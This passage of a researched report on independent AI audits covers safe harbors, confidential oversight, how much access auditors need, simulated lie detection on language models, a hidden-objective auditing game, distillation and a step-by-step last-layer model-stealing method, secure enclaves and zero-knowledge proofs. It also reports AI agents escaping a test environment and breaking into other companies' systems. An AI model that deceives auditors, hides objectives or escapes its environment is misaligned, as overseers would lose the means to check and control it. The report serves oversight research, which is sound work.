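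The idea of a safe harbor for AI safety research comes from computer security. In 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that AI safety research still lacked similar protection. In January 2026 the security company HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbor for AI testing, which CyberScoop described as an attempt to extend the Justice Department's approach to AI. The standard is voluntary, so it protects researchers only where companies adopt it.

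Brundage and colleagues also favor safe harbors, including for commissioned auditors, who may fear being sued by a company whose share price falls after a bad report. They would protect only people who disclose flaws responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. They warn against a law so generous that neither the developer nor the auditor would be liable for harm.

A safe harbor gives a researcher more freedom to publish, but the researcher still has only black-box access. Deep access requires an agreement with the company or a legal order, and it raises the security problem again.

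### Security as the main weakness of deep access

Brundage and colleagues concede that many details about safety are "legitimately confidential". They borrow the term "transparency-security trade-off" from arms control to describe the problem that the facts an inspector most needs are often the ones the owner most needs to protect. A financial auditor has to keep a company's quarterly revenue secret only briefly, until the company announces its results, but stolen model weights remain useful for as long as the model is competitive. An insider could carry them out of a data center on a USB stick.

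The proposed protections include familiar measures such as work on the company's premises, monitored computers, background checks and dividing the most sensitive facts among several auditors. Technology that would let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets has so far worked only in trials on small models that no company sells.

The danger also grows with the depth of the audit, so the audits the public would learn most from are the hardest to justify on security grounds. An AAL-3 audit involves many subcontractors over several years, which raises the risk of a leak. An AAL-1 audit exposes much less, but the auditor must rely heavily on the company's own statements.

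### An auditor who reports pass or fail

Advocates of confidential oversight would let fewer people see the evidence. Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues (2021), in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, write about automated systems on which lives or large sums depend, such as self-driving cars, medical devices and trading software. Their auditor would check three things:

- whether the company assessed the risks before putting the system to use;
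- whether the system keeps a record from which investigators can reconstruct a failure, as an aircraft's flight recorder does;
- whether it obeys the rules of each place and industry in which it operates.

Experts would turn laws, guidelines and good practice into rules that a company either meets or doesn't. For a résumé screener, one rule might require the vendor to compare the screener's scores with the later job performance of the people hired. The auditor would read the comparison, and the public would learn only that the vendor had passed. Falco and colleagues say this would protect companies' intellectual property from "excess transparency".

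Pass-or-fail rules also partly address BSA's complaint that two auditors can reach different verdicts, since both would apply the same test. But someone has to write the rules first, and for many frontier risks nobody knows what the passing threshold should be. A pass-or-fail result also doesn't show how narrowly a system passed.

The audit would not depend on the company's goodwill. Insurers could refuse to cover an unaudited system, courts could treat the lack of an audit as a sign of carelessness, and government agencies could fine a company or shut it down.

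Falco and colleagues want more openness about accidents than about designs. They want companies to tell the public about known risks, and they would require the publication of anonymous data on failures and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). That goes further than American aviation, where reporting of individual incidents is voluntary and the public sees only approved analyses of the combined data. They therefore concede most of the trade-secret objection but give companies much less protection from bad publicity.

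They are vague about what happens when the auditor is wrong. They write that the independent auditor would protect society with a "liability shield" but do not explain how. Elsewhere they acknowledge that AI auditors are not legally liable for misrepresenting a system's safety. They expect the risk to an auditor's reputation, and perhaps revocable licenses, to keep auditors honest.

### Government as the keeper of secrets

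A government agency can also hold companies' secrets. In their comparison of nine audit regimes, Stein and colleagues looked at when public bodies do the auditing themselves. They scored each regime on how badly a failure could hurt outsiders, how poorly people understand the risk, how costly it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the auditor's information is. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where these scores were high and a few companies dominated the market.

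Public bodies judge the evidence on the cybersecurity of nuclear power plants themselves and share the work of collecting it with the plants' own staff, because a failure could be catastrophic and the documents are restricted. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part in the deepest tests of AI models for a similar reason. Others could use a report on how testers defeated a model's safeguards to do the same.

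The scores rest on rough measures, such as the secrecy classification of typical documents. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that politics and historical accident also shaped these regimes. They estimate that a country as large as the United States could need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. The small number of frontier developers makes this easier. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire and keep enough experts. They also don't want one institution to hold so much power over AI, so they prefer private auditors under public supervision.

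California has moved toward government checks without going that far. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, describes the thinking behind SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, and gives government bodies a role in verifying their claims. The resulting evidence is supposed to help legislators write better laws later. Singer and colleagues say the state still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Until it does, it will be trusting companies without being able to verify much of what they claim.

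### Public trust and capture

Under confidential oversight, the public has to trust a conclusion without seeing the reasoning behind it, which is easier when the overseer has no incentive to please the company. Regulators and auditors sometimes come to serve the industry they are supposed to check, a problem known as capture, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice it.

Aviation does not clearly support either case. Public bodies are heavily involved in its audits, yet Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. A public body can be formally in charge and still rely on the company's account. Stein and colleagues suggest that government teams testing AI models might include senior people from the developer, which would add expertise but could create the same dependence.

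Private auditors are not inherently safer. Brundage and colleagues argue that the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard show what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Rules for financial auditors often treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to its independence. A firm that audits only frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each one below 15%, and there may not be that many.

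People also move between the two sides. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves give a suspicious reader a reason to want to see the evidence, though they don't prove bias, and the field has few experts to draw on.

A confidential finding might achieve little under Anthropic's draft federal bill. Bot Mutiny reports that the government could block a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. If an evaluator found a smaller danger and nobody published the finding, the government could not block the model under the bill, and customers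 would not know to avoid it.

### The factual questions in dispute

The companies, the advocates of deep access and the advocates of confidential oversight all make assumptions about matters of fact:

- How many more faults does an auditor find with grey-box access, white-box access or internal documents than with a customer account? If the answer is very few, companies have good reason to refuse the rest.
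- How often do auditors leak secrets, and how far can secure premises, software and contracts prevent it? Deep access is hard to defend for the most valuable secrets if these protections fail.
- Does publicity make companies repair faults sooner, or does it make them look for fewer faults and write less down?
- Do auditors soften their findings when the company pays them or controls the redactions? Confidential oversight depends especially on the answer, because outsiders can't check the work.
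- Do companies, auditors and governments mean the same kind of event when they report an incident? If not, a company that reports more incidents than its rivals may simply be counting more things.
- Can investigators agree on what caused an incident, and can they tell whether the remedy worked? Without that, a published explanation may mislead readers, as companies fear, and a confidential auditor's "pass" may mean little.

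## How much access an audit needs and what each level exposes

To decide how much to show an auditor, a company needs to know how many more faults each extra kind of access would help the auditor find, and what an outsider could copy with it. Until recently, the evidence on faults was mostly expert argument and a few demonstrations. An experiment from November 2026 measured how much auditors gained from extra access on three tasks. The evidence on copying comes mainly from researchers' attacks and accusations against competitors.

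### What an auditor misses with outputs alone

An auditor with black-box access can't test every possible input, so they have to guess which ones are worth trying. As Casper, Ezell and colleagues point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), this means the auditor tends to miss rare failures, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only when given a particular trigger phrase.

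Such an auditor can't examine the parts of a system separately either. When a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the model itself may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. The difference matters if someone later steals the model and runs it without the filter.

A company that knows the test can also correct the tested behavior without fixing the underlying flaw. For example, if the vendor of a résumé screener expects an auditor to swap first names, it could delete names before scoring but still penalize career gaps.

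With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use those calculations to search systematically for failures. The auditor can also study which internal processes produce a behavior. Casper and colleagues classify access to code, training data and non-public documentation separately, as "outside-the-box" access. These materials help an auditor choose better tests and trace a fault to a decision made during development.

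Google had taken the opposite view in 2021, when it told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Their own review of what each kind of access makes possible shows that some tests can't be done from outside, but not how often those tests would change an auditor's verdict.

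### An experiment with simulated auditors

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure the difference. They replaced the human auditor with a small neural network called a probe. The probe receives only what the auditor may see, and it learns to give a verdict from examples for which the researchers know the right answer. They varied three resources independently:

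- access, starting with the model's output, then adding raw scores or probabilities, then the activations of one internal layer after another, beginning with the layer nearest the output;
- data, meaning the number of queries whose responses the auditor has;
- compute, meaning the size of the probe.

The researchers trained the probe 64 times for every combination, with different random choices each time, and tested it on cases not used in training. If two combinations give equally good audits, an auditor can trade one resource for another. A company that refuses to reveal an internal layer might agree to thirty times as many queries, and the experiment can show whether the audit would be as good.

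### Measuring a fairness gap

The first task was to estimate a model's fairness gap, which Goyal and colleagues define as the difference between its average predictions for two groups. A screener that passes 50% of men and 30% of women has a gap of 0.20.

Researchers trained 1,650 tiny classifiers on artificial data, deliberately pushing some toward larger or smaller gaps. A probe then estimated each classifier's gap from between 4 and 100 queries. Making the probe larger reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Adding queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

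An auditor can measure a fairness gap by counting outputs, if there are enough of them. Suppose about half of all applicants pass. With 50 test applicants from each group, chance alone typically shifts the measured gap by about 0.10 in either direction. With 5,000 from each group, the shift is about 0.01. Access to the screening model's weights would not make the smaller sample more representative.

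Companies have a good case for keeping model internals private in the kind of bias audit that New York City requires, but a poor one for withholding records of who applied and who passed. An audit with a wider purpose may need more access. Casper and colleagues note that a system can satisfy simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. For example, a screener might penalize women for career gaps but favor them on another measure, so that the averages for men and women are equal even though individual women lose jobs unfairly.

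### Catching falsified answers

An auditor also needs to know that the answers are real. When asked how the screener treats one applicant, a vendor could secretly run a similar applicant who gets the opposite decision and report that result instead. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with another 1,500 small classifiers and tested whether the probe could tell honest responses from substituted ones.

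They scored the probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen falsified response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. For example, suppose a detector gives two falsified responses scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest ones 0.6 and 0.2. It ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly but puts the 0.4 below the 0.6, so its AUROC is 0.75. A detector that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

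When the probe had access only to the model's yes-or-no predictions, it scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Either answer is plausible on its own, so an auditor would have to know the model already to spot a wrong one. Averaged over all amounts of data and compute, access to the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08. The internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05, probably because it preserves details that later layers discard. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data helped little.

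The gain from access also depends on how carefully the company cheats. The researchers had chosen substitutes for which the model was about as confident in its answer as it was for the real applicant. In a side experiment, they dropped this precaution and used the most similar applicant with the opposite result. These applicants tended to be borderline cases with scores close to zero, so the raw score alone was enough to detect the substitution almost perfectly.

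A company willing to report a false prediction might also invent activations to match. In the simulation, the activations were real but belonged to the wrong applicant. Goyal and colleagues expect that faking several layers consistently would be harder than changing one answer, but they didn't test this. If auditors can run the model themselves, they can more simply repeat the query and compare the results. To detect this kind of fraud, controlling the test may be more useful than getting more data from the company.

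### Detecting lies by a language model

The third task used four language models whose weights anyone can download: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (sizes in billions of parameters). Liars' Bench, an existing collection of transcripts, contains their replies to questions such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city. In some transcripts, hidden instructions told the model to answer truthfully, and in others to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the text of the instructions.

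These are the average AUROC scores across the four models with the largest probe:

| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Reply text and a summary of token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five more internal layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to internal layers scores 0.90, which means it ranks one pair in ten wrongly. With access to one layer as well, it scores 0.98 and ranks one pair in fifty wrongly. An auditor with one layer and only 100 transcripts scores 0.92, so thirty times as much data does not quite make up for the missing layer.

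The 0.90 result uses the probabilities the model gave to the words in its reply, so it is not purely black-box. An ordinary customer who sees only text would get 0.86.

Almost all the benefit of internal access came from the layer nearest the output. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. A company could therefore refuse access to most of its model's internal layers without weakening this audit much.

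Results varied widely between models, which the average does not show. With 3,000 transcripts and a smaller probe, reply text alone gave 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. On Mistral, more data could also make up for the missing layers. A regulator who set an access rule after testing Gemma might give an auditor of Mistral too little access.

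The detector may also be less useful in practice than its AUROC of 0.98 suggests. A detector with that score might catch 93% of lies and wrongly flag 7% of honest replies. About half of the replies in the experiment were lies. If only 100 of 10,000 replies were lies, the detector would catch 93 of them but also flag about 690 honest ones, and an auditor would have to examine nearly 800 replies by other means.

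### Lies the auditor has not met before

Goyal and colleagues then tested the probes, without retraining them, on other kinds of lies. In one set, the user stated a harmful purpose and the model falsely denied knowing the answer to a question. In another, the model picked a different multiple-choice answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. In a third, it described itself as the opposite of how it usually did.

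With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new kinds. For multiple-choice lies it was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. More training data made the problem slightly worse on average for probes with access to internal layers. More access also made it worse for some kinds of lie.

The likely reason is that the probe learned to detect the training situation as well as lying. The researchers produced the activations by running each transcript through the model with the hidden instructions included. The activations may therefore carry traces of the order to deceive, and a probe can score well by recognizing them. Safety auditors care most about cases where a model lies without being told to, and those cases contain no such order.

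This result weakens the case for internal access that the 0.98 score seems to support, but it doesn't justify relying on outputs alone. Probes still did better on the self-description lies with more access. The result mainly shows that an auditor with access to internals needs examples of many kinds of lie, and that a high score on one kind is weak evidence of a high score on the others. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which white-box lie detectors only weakly outperformed black-box ones.

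### From simulated auditors to real ones

A real audit differs from these simulations in ways that could make access either more or less valuable. In the simulations, the probe was always trained on labeled examples of a known problem, either lies or substituted answers. An auditor at a frontier developer rarely has replies already labeled as lies, and much of the job is discovering which questions to ask.

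The probe also could not choose its queries. A human auditor can follow up an odd reply with ten variations, which might make black-box access more productive than it was in the experiment. An auditor with white-box access could also retrain the model or search for inputs that make it fail, which the probe could not do. Goyal and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound because a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

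Two of the three tasks used classifiers with five inputs and fewer than 900 parameters. The third, lie detection, used language models with up to 72 billion parameters. It comes closer to a frontier audit, but it covers a single question and uses models that were already public. The experiment tested access only up to activations, so it did not measure the value of weights, training data, logs or interviews with staff.

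The results support the researchers' main recommendation, that laws should specify access, data and compute together for each audit purpose. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors the access "reasonably necessary" for their work. For a bias audit of a hiring tool, that might mean many records but no access to the model's internals. An auditor checking whether a vendor is falsifying its answers would need more than yes-or-no predictions.

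### What a customer account exposes

Even query access, the narrowest form, lets an outsider copy some of a model's abilities. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a great many questions. Companies do this legitimately to make cheaper versions of their own models, but a competitor can also do it to someone else's model without seeing the weights.

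Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named these companies and three more, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, in a joint advisory. According to the advisory, the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, which shortened their development times and reduced their costs. Both claims come from parties with an interest in the dispute, Anthropic and the American government.

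The routes the agencies list were ordinary commercial ones: the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers, resellers that hide who the user is, and premium subscriptions shared among teams. A company can also buy other people's conversations with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as harder to stop than a direct attack.

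An auditor with a customer account adds very little to this risk. The 3,000 transcripts of the lie-detection experiment are about 0.02% of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted. The auditor adds more risk if the model is unreleased or has its safeguards switched off, because the auditor then sees answers that no customer can get.

Measures against distillation may harm audits more than audits harm secrecy. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that, by October 2026, new defenses had reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. These defenses include limits on access to Claude's reasoning, the text a model produces before its answer, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Auditors want that text too, because it may show why a model refused a request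 or whether it treated the request as a test.

The security agencies also advise companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation, and to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can. An uninvited researcher who sends thousands of automated test questions from a new account may look much the same. The researcher could then receive altered answers without knowing it, since the experiment with falsified answers suggests that the changes may not be detectable from outputs alone. Registering the account with the company would prevent this, but the company would then know which questions are part of the audit.

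Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days, as a company changes its models and the software around them. They want automated monitoring of a model's public behavior between deeper examinations. Outside audits by customers have an advantage over deeper ones here, because this monitoring needs little more than an account.

### What probabilities and internal layers expose

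In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used token probabilities available to customers to copy the entire last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. The developers had not intended customers to be able to learn this much from the probabilities.

The attack relies on the way a language model produces its scores. The model first reduces everything it has read to a list of *h* internal numbers, which we can call **g**. Its last layer, a table of weights **W**, turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

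scores = **W** × **g**

The vocabulary is much larger than *h*. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and an *h* between 4,096 and 8,192. Every list of scores is a mixture of the same *h* columns of **W**, so once an attacker has collected enough lists, each new one is a combination of earlier ones. The point at which this begins reveals *h*. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, then recovers **W**, except for a change of coordinates that the attacker can't determine.

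No commercial interface showed the full list of scores, but some reported the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let users raise the score of any token. The researchers could reconstruct the rest of the list by raising the scores of different tokens in turn. They found that *h* was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also found *h* for the larger gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that copying that model's last layer would cost less than $2,000.

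Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission to extract the layers, and they deleted the data afterward. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. The last layer is only a small part of a model and could not run a chatbot on its own. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) briefly surveys research that extracted other isolated parts, including the rule a system uses to pick its next token.

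An auditor who receives a model's full probabilities has access that OpenAI and Google made harder for customers to get. The exposure is modest, limited to the model's last layer and a clue to its size. The gain for lie detection was also small, with probabilities raising the score from 0.86 to 0.90.

Access to an internal layer gives the auditor much more information but also exposes more, because someone with both the final activations and the full scores could calculate **W** exactly by solving linear equations. Activations could also help a competitor train an imitation, since they contain more information than text.

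The lie detector did not need all of that information, however. For each reply, Goyal and colleagues averaged a layer's activations over all the tokens and compressed the result, which had between 5,120 and 8,192 numbers, to 256. A simpler statistical method given the uncompressed averages from one layer scored 0.99 to 1.00 on the four models, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the compressed ones. For an audit with a fixed question, a company might therefore hand over a summary that is of little use to a rival, but an auditor still looking for the right question would need something closer to the original.

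### What weights and documents expose

Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself and doesn't need millions of queries or months of training to imitate it. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up only about 140 gigabytes.

The best evidence that such access helps comes from a game described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective it did not reveal, then asked teams of auditors to investigate it. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with the weights and the training data uncovered the objective, while the team limited to the ordinary interface did not.

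The game is closer to a real audit than the simulations are, because people had to work out what was wrong. But it involved very few teams and only one model, so differences in skill or luck could explain part of the result. The successful auditors also had the training data. If that data revealed the objective, a company could help auditors just as much by letting them search the data, without sharing the weights.

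Auditors may not need a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets an auditor run any procedure on the model but not copy its parameters. They say this permits every white-box technique they list, including retraining. If safeguards against leakage work, a company can allow these techniques without taking its greatest risk, which is handing over a copy of the weights.

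Documents such as training records may show a rival how to build a company's next model, whereas stolen weights would give it the current one. An auditor can also remember a useful fact from a document without taking a copy. No experiment comparable to Goyal and colleagues' has measured how many more faults auditors find when they have documents.

Companies sometimes grant one kind of deep access but refuse a shallower kind. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. An audit normally starts with the ability to query the model, but the researchers could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues.

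### Have auditors leaked secrets?

None of the copying described above went through an auditor. The accused distillers used accounts, resellers and subscriptions, and the researchers who copied OpenAI's last layers had permission. In October 2026, AI agents reportedly got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). That incident supports the general worry that outsiders' systems can become a way in, but the outsider was a software supplier rather than an auditor.

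This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because few auditors have had deep access to a frontier developer and neither side has much reason to announce a leak. Even if 20 deep audits had taken place without a leak, the true risk could still be as high as 14% per audit, since at that rate about one in twenty sets of 20 audits would have no leaks. A company could not accept that much risk to its most valuable model.

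Companies already sell access to their models to millions of people, and competitors have allegedly used that access to copy the models' abilities on an industrial scale. Refusing an auditor the same access for a shallower audit therefore protects almost no secrets.

### A study that could settle the question

A better test would combine the realism of the auditing game with the controlled comparisons of the simulations. An independent group would plant faults in several systems, including a hiring tool and a large language model, without telling the auditors what the faults were. It would then randomly assign teams different levels of access: a customer account, probabilities and selected layers, supervised use of the weights, or documents. Some teams would get the weights without the training data, and others the reverse. All teams would have the same time and budget, and the group would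 count false alarms as well as faults found.

The same study could measure exposure by giving a separate team, playing the competitor, everything the auditors had seen or written down. The team would then try to rebuild the model or reconstruct its training method. That would show how much secrecy the company would lose for each extra fault the auditors found, which neither the simulations nor the auditing game measured.

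If 30% of teams with a customer account found a given fault, and 70% of teams with access to the model's weights did, such a study would need about 24 teams in each group to have a good chance of showing that the difference was not luck. Few organizations can audit a frontier model, so each team would probably have to examine several systems with different faults. Developers would also have to cooperate, at least by lending an older model whose secrets have lost most of their value.

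## Protecting secrets during an audit, by technical means and by law

Auditors often need to use a secret but not to keep it. Someone who tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests has to run the model, but does not need to keep a copy of its weights. A company can therefore protect its secrets by supervising auditors on its premises, returning only agreed measurements, running the test inside secure hardware, or proving the result mathematically. If the company refuses all of these, the audit depends on whether a law or a court can compel it to cooperate.

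### Working on the company's premises

The oldest method is to have auditors examine secret material in the company's offices. Both sides first agree in writing what the audit covers. The company then vets a few members of the audit team, who sign a stricter non-disclosure agreement than their colleagues do. They work on company computers that block copying and log every file they open. A company employee checks their notes for secrets before the notes leave the building, and the rest of the team works from those notes. Brundage and colleagues suggest this kind of arrangement for information too sensitive to give the whole team. METR's researchers at Anthropic work in a similar way, on company-issued laptops.

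This method works better than the others for reviewing documents and interviewing people. An auditor who reads in meeting minutes that managers overruled a failed safety test can ask to see the test, and then ask an engineer who was at the meeting what happened.

A confidentiality agreement protects some secrets better than others. An auditor can't memorize 140 gigabytes of weights, but could easily remember that a company trains its models on mathematics before poetry. If the auditor later reveals this, the company can sue for breach of the agreement, but by then a rival may have used the idea, and the company would have to show where the rival got it. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. The proposal is meant to keep auditors independent, but the wait would also give secrets time to lose their value.

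Protecting secrets can also put the auditor at a disadvantage. The company can see from its logs which files interest the auditor and guess what the auditor suspects. An employee who checks the auditor's notes for trade secrets can also remove an embarrassing fact.

### Interfaces that return only agreed measurements

A company can also run the auditor's calculations itself, without giving the auditor access to its records. Suppose an auditor wants the impact ratios of a vendor's résumé screener. The vendor supplies a mock version of its records, with the same columns but invented applicants. The auditor writes a program to calculate the ratios and tests it on the mock data. The vendor reads and approves the program, runs it on the real records and sends back only the ratios. The applicants' names, races and scores never leave the vendor's computers.

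PySyft, a software library from the nonprofit OpenMined, supports this routine of mock data, submitted code and approval. Medical researchers use a related approach on MedPerf, a platform that lets hospitals help test AI models without handing over their patients' records.

Measurements can still reveal more than either side intended. If the average score of 100 applicants is 62.00, and it rises to 62.20 when the auditor adds one more applicant, that person scored about 82. An auditor who may ask unlimited questions can rebuild the records one by one this way. The company therefore has to limit the number of questions or refuse questions about small groups, and both restrictions make the audit less thorough.

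The more serious weakness is that the company runs the program. It could use doctored records, or a better model than the one customers use, and the auditor would still receive a plausible number. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, a detector given only yes-or-no answers could not tell substituted answers from genuine ones.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarize or analyze documents too sensitive to share directly. A company might let such a system search a year of internal messages for signs that staff ignored a test result, and release only its findings. The auditor would then have to trust that the system noticed what a person would have noticed, and that the company gave it all the messages.

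### Running the test inside secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't normally read. With an enclave, neither side has to trust the other to run the test honestly. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe an audit of this kind, which goes roughly as follows:

1. One party rents a computer with a secure chip and starts the audit software on it. The manufacturer has built secret numbers into the chip and published a certificate, so anyone can recognize the chip's digital signature.
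2. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it. This signed statement is called an attestation. If anyone changed a single line of the software, the fingerprint would change.
3. The company and the auditor each compare the fingerprint with that of software they have inspected. If it matches, the company sends its weights and the auditor sends the test questions, both encrypted.
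4. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. Either may black out parts of its own code, provided the software confirms that those parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result to one or both parties, and shuts down, which destroys the key that encrypted its memory.

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. If a company sees the questions, they may end up in its training data, by design or by accident, and its next model will score well without being any safer. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of such leakage for about half of 31 models. Using an ordinary customer account doesn't protect the questions, because the company receives each one as readable text.

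Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The guarantee fails if the manufacturer's keys leak or if the manufacturer helps the computer's owner cheat. The owner may also find a way to attack the chip without the manufacturer's help. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD server chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which an outside thief rarely has. But an AI company that hosts the audit in its own data center has that access, and the auditor needs protection from that company most.

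### Pilots on secure hardware

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype at the University of Cambridge, described in *Attestable Audits* (2025). They ran three standard tests, of 500 prompts each, on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit into the enclave. Because the enclave could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs language models, it processed only 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 for an uncompressed copy of the model on an ordinary GPU. At those speeds, processing 100,000 tokens takes about 15 hours and costs $5.80 in the enclave, against 8 minutes and $0.12 on the GPU.

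Most of that difference came from the lack of a GPU. On an ordinary processor with the same number of cores and no enclave, the cost was $2.61, so the enclave roughly doubled the price. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the questions in a general-knowledge test correctly, against 58.9% for the uncompressed copy, so the audit results partly reflected the compression.

Newer GPUs have secure modes that remove most of this penalty. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 in which secure mode reduced the amount of text processed by 2.9% when the chip handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one.

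Google and several partners used an H100 chip for the pilot that Trask and colleagues published in November 2026. AVERI, a nonprofit research institute, audited Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a model Google sells to customers. It used reserve questions from a private test called AILuminate. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI staff decrypted and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second private test on the same model. Trask and colleagues believe that nobody had previously protected one organization's commercial model and another's private test in this way. A 2024 trial with the British AI safety institute and Anthropic used GPT-2, an old public model, and a test with five rows.

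The paper doesn't report how the model scored, so the pilot shows that two organizations can complete such an audit but not whether they would learn anything new from it. It also fell short of its own design in three ways:

- Google's code for running the model relied on functions of its own, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or confine it to the approved list, and agreed to go ahead anyway.
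- Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and check that they got the same fingerprint.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

Google supplied the model and the cloud computers, and confirmed that the computers were running the right software. The model's weights were never at much risk, because they stayed on Google's cloud. The secrecy of AVERI's questions depended partly on Google's good faith, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Trask and colleagues say they will work on these gaps.

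Model size is another obstacle. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 GPU holds 80, so the weights alone would require 13 GPUs with secure connections to one another. But Trask and colleagues now see legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, more than the cost of computing.

### Proving an error rate without showing the model

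A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. It relies on mathematics rather than on a chip manufacturer. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed an audit that uses such proofs for language models, and the same steps would work for a simpler system.

Suppose a vendor claims that its résumé screener is wrong about fewer than 5% of applicants. An auditor has 1,000 old applications, and a panel of recruiters has decided which of the applicants were qualified. The auditor wants the screener's error rate on this test set. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, write it as

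error rate = (1/n) × Σ [h(x) ≠ y]

*n* is the number of applications, *h*(*x*) is the screener's answer for application *x*, and *y* is the right answer. The bracket is 1 when *h*(*x*) and *y* differ and 0 when they match.

The vendor and auditor first agree on the structure of the model, the formula and the passing mark. The vendor then **commits** to its weights by combining them with a random number, calculating a short code from the result and sending that code to the auditor. The auditor can't work out the weights from the code, and the vendor can't later find different weights that match it.

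The auditor reveals the 1,000 applications only now, because a vendor that had seen them earlier could have trained the screener to get exactly those right. The vendor runs the screener on them, finds 37 wrong answers and reports an error rate of 3.7%.

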